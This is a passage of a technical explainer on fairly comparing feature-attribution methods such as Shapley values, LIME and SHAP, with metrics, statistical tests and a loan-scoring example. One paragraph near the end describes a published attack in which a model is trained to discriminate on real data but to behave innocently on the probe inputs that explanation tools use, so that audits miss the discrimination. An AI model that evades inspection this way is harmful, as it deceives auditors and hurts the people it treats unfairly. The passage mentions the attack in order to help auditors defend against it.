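The comparison also leaves out the size of the credits. If a method gave the best source 90 percent of the credit instead of 40 percent but kept the order the same, Jaccard and tau would not change, even though the publisher's payment would more than double. L2 distance computed on each source's share of the total credit would detect this error, so it would suit this application better than a measure of order alone.

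*Source Attribution in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Nematov, Kalai and colleagues, 2025) also found a mostly stable ranking. The researchers compared approximations with exact Shapley values for ten documents per question, using rank correlations and the overlap of the top one, three and five documents. KernelSHAP came first on most measures, closely followed by ContextCite, which fits a linear model to the results of leaving out random sets of documents. These measures depend only on the documents' order, so their agreement doesn't show that the scores were the right size.

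In a second test, Nematov and colleagues searched for the k documents that most reduced the probability of the original answer when removed together. They then counted what share of these documents each method had in its top k. The figures below are for 100 questions and Llama 8B, with 100 samples for the two approximations.

| Method | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 | k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact Shapley | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
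| ContextCite | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.59 |

ContextCite scores higher than KernelSHAP for the top two and three documents and lower for the top four and five. The gaps are only 0.02 or 0.03, which may well be due to chance with 100 questions. Leave-one-out is last throughout, and its result at k = 5 is weaker than it looks, because picking five of ten documents at random would score 0.50. As in the OR game, leave-one-out can miss both documents when two contain the same fact.

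## Running a fair comparison

The ranking of two methods can depend on the metric, so a fair comparison requires the researcher to set the rules before seeing any scores. Suppose a bank wants to replace exact Shapley values with a method that needs less computation, and tests two candidates, A and B, on 200 loan applicants.

### Fix the target and the reference

Both methods should explain the same model output, use the same baseline and score the same features. Sarpong and Commey suggest a protocol for two methods that disagree. Researchers first check that the output and the features match, then compare the baselines and the treatment of absent features. Finally, they measure each method's approximation error against a run of the same method with more samples. They call the disagreement substantive only if everything matches. Plain gradients and KernelSHAP fail the second check, so a low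 agreement score between them would reflect their different definitions of attribution.

Software can also change the target without warning. Selbæk and Hammer (*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, 2026) found that the standard LIME package stores two copies of its regression coefficients, one with every sign reversed, and that the obvious copy to use is the wrong one. They now run LIME on a model whose output they know rises with one feature and check that the feature's coefficient is positive. The bank could do the same with its loan formula, where the contributions must be (6, −4, 0).

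The meaning of a low score also depends on the reference.

| Reference | Possible reasons for a low score |
|---|---|
| Exact values | The candidate is inaccurate or measures something else |
| Estimated values | Either of these, or the reference is inaccurate |
| Another method | The methods differ, and either or both may be wrong |

### Measure the ceiling

If the reference is an estimate, even a perfect candidate won't match it exactly. Rerunning the reference with new random seeds shows how much of the mismatch comes from the reference itself. Suppose the true vector is r, and two runs give r₁ and r₂ with independent errors of typical length s. With many features, the errors are nearly at right angles to r and to each other, so:

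$$\cos(r_1,r_2)\approx\frac{\|r\|^2}{\|r\|^2+s^2}\qquad\qquad\cos(r,r_1)\approx\sqrt{\cos(r_1,r_2)}$$

If two runs of the reference method have a cosine similarity of 0.81, a candidate that returned the true vector would score about 0.90 against either run. A candidate can therefore score higher than a rerun of the reference without there being an error. Averaging several reference runs raises the maximum score a candidate can be expected to reach.

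Reruns matter most when the features are parts of a prompt to a language model that samples its answers. The value v(S) of each set of features is then random, so even a Shapley computation that covers every set gives a different result each time. The rerun has to sample new answers from the language model, because reusing stored answers from the first run would make the two vectors identical and the ceiling look like 1.

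Randomness can enter in more than one place. In *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story*, Schiller, Chiaburu and colleagues (2026) study attributions for a model's uncertainty instead of its prediction. They estimate uncertainty by randomly switching off parts of a network, and some explanation methods, such as LIME, also sample randomly. They measure repeatability by recomputing each explanation for the same input with different seeds. Changing the seed for only one source of randomness would make the explanations look more repeatable than they are.

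### Measure the floor

The bank also needs a lower reference point for a score, which it can get by scoring vectors with little or no information about the applicant.

| Uninformative vector | What a candidate shows by beating it |
|---|---|
| The reference's scores, shuffled among the features | It gives high scores to the right features |
| The average reference vector of other applicants | It captures something specific to this applicant |
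| All zeros | Its scores are closer to the reference than no scores at all |

The average attribution vector is usually the hardest baseline to beat, because a few features matter for nearly everyone. The all-zero vector serves as a baseline only for relative L2 error, where it always scores 1.

Suppose candidate A has an average cosine of 0.92 and the ceiling is 0.95. A covers 95 percent of the distance from floor to ceiling if the floor is the shuffled vectors' score of 0.40, but only 70 percent if it is the average vector's score of 0.85. A bank that wants to give each applicant an individual explanation should use the 70 percent figure.

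Selbæk and Hammer used floors to check a new measure of explanation quality. They turn an explanation into one curve per feature, which gives the feature's effect at each of its values, and add up the curves to predict the model's output on unseen data. The score is the R² of these predictions, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always predicting the average. SHAP's curves scored 0.80. When they shuffled the values within each curve, the score fell to −0.42.

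For LIME, the score fell only from 0.54 to −0.22. Even wrong curves stayed close to the average prediction because LIME's attributions were small, so the smaller drop doesn't mean that its shuffled curves were more informative. A floor for any measure that depends on size should therefore use vectors with the same norm as the candidate's.

### Report four numbers for each input

For each applicant, the bank should record whether the top features match, the cosine similarity c, the ratio of norms q = ‖a‖/‖r‖, and the relative L2 error e. The last three are linked:

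$$e^2=1+q^2-2qc$$

For the vector (9, 10, 2, 0) and the reference (5, 4, 1, 0), the cosine similarity c is 0.987, the ratio of the vector's length to the reference's length q is 2.10, and the L2 distance divided by the reference's length e is 1.12. Nearly all of the error comes from the difference in length. The formula e² = 1 + q² − 2qc holds for each input but not for averages over inputs, which is one reason to publish the values for each input.

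The bank should also split the results by the reference's margin. Using the reference's margin puts each applicant in the same group for every candidate. Suppose candidate A names the right top feature for 140 of the 200 applicants, or 70 percent:

| Margin, as a share of the reference's norm | Applicants | Matches | Rate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10% | 80 | 36 | 45% | 5.6 points |
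| 10% to 30% | 70 | 56 | 80% | 4.8 points |
| Over 30% | 50 | 48 | 96% | 2.8 points |

Of the 60 mismatches, 44 involve applicants whose top two features were nearly tied. The two mismatches in the last row are more worrying because A missed a clear main reason. Someone should look at those cases individually.

### Choose the main metric first

The main metric should match how the scores will be used. Top-1 agreement fits if applicants will receive one reason, cosine similarity if readers will compare features with each other, and relative L2 error if readers will treat the scores as amounts. The bank should write down its choice before it computes any results. If two methods were equally good and a researcher tried three independent metrics, each with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 14 percent. Real metrics are correlated, so the risk is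 lower, but still above 5 percent.

Comparing many pairs of methods creates the same problem. Selbæk and Hammer compared four methods, which form six pairs. They named these six comparisons as their main tests and labelled everything else exploratory. They used Holm's correction, which multiplies the smallest of the six p-values by six, the next smallest by five and so on.

### Test the difference on the same inputs

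With 200 applicants, a top-1 rate of 70 percent has a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3/200), or 3.2 points. Suppose candidate B matches the reference's top-ranked feature for 128 applicants, or 64 percent. A test that treats the two rates as if they came from separate groups of applicants gives a p-value of about 0.20 for the 6-point gap.

But both candidates explained the same applicants, so those for whom both were right or both were wrong say nothing about which is better. Only the applicants for whom exactly one candidate was right matter. If the candidates were equally good, each would win about half of these cases, as in a series of coin tosses. With n such cases, of which the weaker candidate wins b, the two-sided p-value is:

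$$p=2\sum_{i=0}^{b}\binom{n}{i}\frac{1}{2^n}$$

This is the exact version of McNemar's test. The same 6-point lead can be fairly convincing or quite weak:

| | Both right | Only A right | Only B right | Neither right | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates differ on 30 applicants | 119 | 21 | 9 | 51 | 0.04 |
| Candidates differ on 90 applicants | 89 | 51 | 39 | 21 | 0.25 |

Both rows have overall rates of 70 and 64 percent, so readers cannot tell these situations apart if a paper reports only the rates.

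For cosine similarity and relative error, the bank can subtract B's value from A's for each applicant and test whether the differences centre on zero. A few very large errors can dominate an average, so a rank-based test, such as the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, is often safer.

These tests assume the inputs are independent. Results from two hundred applicants can show which candidate is better for this model and this kind of applicant, but they come from only one dataset. Selbæk and Hammer had 1,040 combinations of real dataset, model type and train-test split, but averaged the results to one value for each of their 13 datasets before testing. Splits of the same dataset share most of their training rows, so counting each separately would overstate the evidence.

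They compared partial dependence plots, which show the average prediction at each value of a feature, with accumulated local effects, which add up small changes in the prediction along a feature's range. The average scores were 0.702 and 0.713, with intervals of about ±0.007 across repeated splits. If the two scores were independent, those intervals would imply a p-value of about 0.03, but with the dataset as the unit, the corrected p-value was 0.78.

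The kind of data can also change which method ranks higher. SHAP beat partial dependence on 12 of the 13 real datasets, by 0.096 on average, but lost on all five synthetic designs with independent features, by 0.005. Selbæk and Hammer had proved that partial dependence gives the best possible sum of separate feature effects when features are independent, so SHAP could have won there only by chance.

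### Test the metrics too

You can test a metric by deliberately damaging an explanation and checking whether the explanation's score gets worse. The table shows four kinds of damage to the reference (5, 4, 1, 0).

| Damage | Same top feature | Cosine similarity | Relative L2 error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double every score | Yes | 1 | 1.00 |
| Swap the first two scores | No | 0.976 | 0.22 |
| Swap the last two scores | Yes | 0.976 | 0.22 |
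| Reverse the sign of the second score | Yes | 0.24 | 1.23 |

Both swaps give the same cosine similarity and relative error, but only the first changes the main reason. If that difference matters to the bank, it also needs to measure top-1 agreement.

Selbæk and Hammer ran a large version of this test on metrics that compare an explanation with the model rather than with another explanation. They added noise to each curve, with a standard deviation of 0.5, 1 or 2 times the curve's own variation, and also tried shuffling its values. They counted how often each metric scored the intact explanation above the damaged one. Random scores would rank the intact explanation higher half the time.

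| Metric | What it measures | Noise 0.5 | Noise 2 | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | Whether removing high-scored features changes the output more | 0.94 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Rebuilt predictions | R² of predictions made from the curves | 0.93 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Max-sensitivity | Largest change in the explanation after a tiny change to the input | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Infidelity | Squared error in predicting how the output responds to small changes | 0.76 | 0.96 | 0.35 |
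| Sparseness | Concentration of the scores, by Gini index | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| Complexity | Spread of the scores, by entropy | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.28 |

The damaged explanation usually did better on sparseness and complexity. Noise tends to inflate a few attribution scores at random, which makes the explanation look more concentrated. Neither metric is meant to measure faithfulness, but a benchmark that lists them beside faithfulness metrics may lead readers to think a better score means a truer explanation.

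Infidelity detected heavy noise but rated the shuffled explanation better than the unshuffled one about two times in three. Selbæk and Hammer attribute this to shuffling, which keeps the sizes of the scores, while infidelity mainly tests size. That would explain a rate near one half, but not two in three, so part of the cause remains unknown.

Selbæk and Hammer point out a limitation of the test. They damaged curves and then derived attributions from them, and damaging the attribution vectors directly might rank the metrics differently. Their own metric, the rebuilt predictions, did not differ significantly from faithfulness correlation (p = 0.37).

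### Check whether a metric is consistent

An older check is whether a metric ranks the methods in the same order for every input. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, borrowed Krippendorff's alpha for this purpose from research on psychological tests:

$$\alpha=1-\frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

D<sub>o</sub> is the observed disagreement between the rankings for different inputs, and D<sub>e</sub> is the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha is 1 if every input gives the same ranking and 0 if the rankings are random. Researchers often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable.

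Tomsett and colleagues used four attribution methods to explain an image classifier's output for 10,000 small photographs. They also included an edge detector, which outlines the shapes in an image without using the classifier. For their main metric, they replaced up to 100 pixels, starting with the highest-scored, and measured how far the classifier's output fell. The highest alpha for any version of any metric was 0.48, or 0.37 without the edge detector.

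Small details of the test also changed which method ranked first. Gradient times input came first when the researchers replaced pixels with the average colour, and SHAP came first when they used random colours. When they replaced the lowest-scored pixels first, which should barely affect the output, the edge detector was among the best. A metric fails a basic test if it gives a top score to an explanation unrelated to the model, and the researchers would have missed this failure without the edge detector as a floor.

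The average ranking can be right even when alpha is low. Suppose method A beats method B on 70 of 100 inputs. The paired test gives a p-value below 0.0001, so A is clearly better on average, but alpha is only 0.16. With two methods, alpha reaches 0.65 only when one wins on about 90 percent of inputs. A bank can therefore use alpha to judge whether the method that is best on average is also likely to be best for the next applicant.

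A high alpha doesn't show that the metric is valid. A metric that always ranked the method with the smallest scores first would be perfectly consistent. Tomsett and colleagues note that reliability is necessary for validity but not sufficient.

In *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain*, Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2022) extended earlier work on a single network and dataset to 14 attribution methods and eight image datasets, with random scores as the baseline. They confirmed that different metrics seem to measure different things, and found that results on one dataset did not necessarily carry over to another. Schiller and colleagues got a more encouraging result for uncertainty attributions, where most of their eight metrics ranked the methods consistently from one input to the next. Agreement between methods was still low, however, and they conclude that no single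 metric is enough.

### What to write down

Sarpong and Commey end their survey with a ten-item checklist for studies that use feature attributions. These are the items that matter most for a comparison, with an example of what the bank might write.

| Item | Example for the bank |
|---|---|
| Model and output | Log-odds of repayment, from the current scoring model |
| Features and display | 12 original columns, signed scores, no rescaling |
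| Baseline | Average of 1,000 recent applicants |
| Treatment of absent features | Values from the baseline applicants, ignoring correlations |
| Sampling | 2,000 random orders per applicant, five seeds, with the variance between runs |
| Faithfulness and stability | At least one metric of each |

The remaining items cover the path or sampling strategy, the mathematical properties the method satisfies, a test with randomised weights or data, and the method's known weaknesses in that setting. The bank should complete the list separately for each candidate and for the reference.

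The checklist is for studies that report attributions, not specifically for comparisons, so it doesn't require a floor, a paired test or a main metric chosen in advance. It also allows infidelity as a faithfulness metric. Given Selbæk and Hammer's results, it would be wise to use a different metric or to test infidelity on shuffled explanations first.

### Agreement without correctness

Even when a careful comparison shows that two methods agree, both may be wrong about the model. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* measured agreement and causal effects on the same features. The features came from a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses a language model's internal activity as many features, few of which are active at once. The researchers trained two small classifiers, called probes, to predict from these features whether a film review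 was positive. One probe was linear and the other was a small neural network.

The probes were explained with SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient times input (with the input measured from a baseline). For the neural probe, rank correlations between the three methods ranged from 0.42 to 0.80 across 116 features. For the linear probe, the methods gave identical attributions, as the algebra requires.

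The researchers then increased each feature in the language model, GPT-2 small, and recorded how much this changed the model's preference for "wonderful" over "awful". The table shows the rank correlation between each method's average scores and these effects. An asterisk marks results that remained significant after correction for multiple tests.

| Probe | Method | Correlation with the size of the effect | Correlation with the signed effect |
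|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | All three methods | 0.26* | −0.05 |
| Linear | The probe's own weights | 0.10 | 0.41* |
| Neural | SHAP | 0.28* | −0.16 |
| Neural | Integrated gradients | 0.28* | −0.05 |
| Neural | Gradient times input | 0.20 | −0.03 |

For the linear probe, the three methods agreed perfectly but had no detectable ability to predict the direction of a feature's effect. The study concludes that agreement between methods is not evidence of causal faithfulness.

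The conclusion is right, but the numbers probably understate the methods' performance because the table averages scores over many sentences. For the linear probe, a feature's average score is its weight times the difference between its mean in 2,000 test sentences and its mean in 100 baseline sentences. Both sets are random samples from the same collection, so this difference is mostly noise and its sign is nearly random. Scores for individual sentences avoid this problem. Among active features, SHAP's per-sentence scores had average correlations of 0.14 (linear probe) and 0.09 (neural probe) with the signed effect of removing a feature, which is better but still weak.

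The attributions also explained the probes, while the researchers measured effects on GPT-2's own output. They chose this mismatch because people who study such features usually want to know what the language model does. A low correlation therefore doesn't show that SHAP misdescribed the probe, and for the linear probe its scores were exact Shapley values. All three methods gave correct information about the probe but little about GPT-2, a problem that measuring agreement can't detect because methods can agree while explaining the wrong function.

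The researchers also edited sentences so that they knew what had changed. When they added a positive or negative clause to a neutral sentence, SHAP was fairly good at distinguishing randomly chosen features from those whose activity had changed, with an AUC of 0.79 (0.5 is guessing). When they deleted the one emotional word from a sentence, the AUC was 0.52. The measure of GPT-2's preference moved in the expected direction for only 70 percent of the additions and 77 percent of the deletions, which limits how well any method could have done.

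### Training a model so that explanations agree

Agreement can also rise because the model changes. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* trained neural networks with a penalty, based on a mix of Pearson and Spearman correlation, that grows when plain gradients and integrated gradients disagree. On the California Housing dataset, the share of feature pairs that these two methods put in the same order rose from 87 to 96 percent on unseen data. For SmoothGrad and LIME, which the penalty did not include, it rose from 56 to 79 percent.

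The researchers measured how much the penalty reduced accuracy. They also checked whether the explanations were still useful by training networks on data with as many random "junk" columns as real ones. A good explanation of a good model should rarely place a junk column in the top five. The last two columns of the table show how often SHAP did so, before and after the penalty.

| Dataset | Accuracy: linear model | Accuracy: ordinary network | Accuracy: with penalty | Junk in SHAP's top five: ordinary | Junk in SHAP's top five: with penalty |
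|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank Marketing | 74.4% | 79.1% | 79.0% | 17.1% | 12.0% |
| California Housing | 81.5% | 84.9% | 83.2% | 8.7% | 20.4% |
| Electricity | 73.3% | 81.3% | 80.1% | 16.0% | 9.5% |

Accuracy fell slightly in absolute terms, but on California Housing the drop halved the network's accuracy advantage over a linear model. With a penalty based on Pearson correlation alone, the network's accuracy fell to 80.3 percent, below the linear model's.

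Random rankings would put junk in the top five more than 98 percent of the time, so the explanations had not become meaningless. The paper finds no systematic increase in junk across datasets and methods. This holds for Bank Marketing and Electricity, where no method got worse, but on California Housing five of the six methods got worse, and SHAP's rate more than doubled. SHAP's explanations may have become less accurate, or the new network may have actually used the junk columns, and the test can't distinguish between the two. It also doesn't check whether the explanations rank the real features correctly.

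The penalty made the networks more linear, which should make the methods agree more. But linearity can't fully account for the higher agreement, because weight decay also made the networks more linear and barely improved agreement. Both techniques changed the model and left the explanation methods the same, so higher agreement after such training isn't evidence that the earlier explanations were wrong or that the new ones are more faithful.

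The researchers argue that consensus among attribution methods works as a "sanity check", though they accept that it doesn't by itself make a model easier to interpret. If the methods agree, the choice between them matters less to the people who use the explanations. This would help a bank, for example, because an applicant's main reason for refusal would no longer depend on which software the bank had installed. The study did not test whether people make better decisions with models on which the methods agree.

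### When agreement counts as evidence

Agreement between two methods is good evidence that they are right if they make mistakes independently. Suppose there are ten features, and each method names the right top feature 70 percent of the time. When a method is wrong, it is equally likely to name any of the other nine. Both methods are right for 49 percent of inputs, and both name the same wrong feature for 1 percent, so when they agree, they are right 98 percent of the time.

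Now suppose a shared flaw makes both methods rank the same wrong feature first for 20 percent of inputs. Their errors on the remaining inputs are independent, and each method is still right for 70 percent of inputs overall.

| | Independent errors | Partly shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Each method is right | 70% | 70% |
| The methods agree | 50% | 81% |
| They are right when they agree | 98% | 75% |

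The methods with shared errors agree far more often, but their agreement justifies only 5 points more confidence than one method alone would.

Many popular methods share sources of error. Integrated gradients and gradient times input both rely on the network's gradients. LIME and KernelSHAP both query the model on unrealistic inputs. Sarpong and Commey describe an attack by Slack and colleagues that exploits this. The attackers trained a model that discriminated on real data but behaved harmlessly on the unrealistic inputs, so LIME and KernelSHAP could both produce explanations that hid the discrimination. Agreement between the two would have falsely reassured an auditor.

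A bank that wants agreement to count as evidence should compare methods that could fail for different reasons, such as one based on gradients and one that replaces features with realistic values. It should also change some applicants' features and check whether the model's output changes as the explanations predict.
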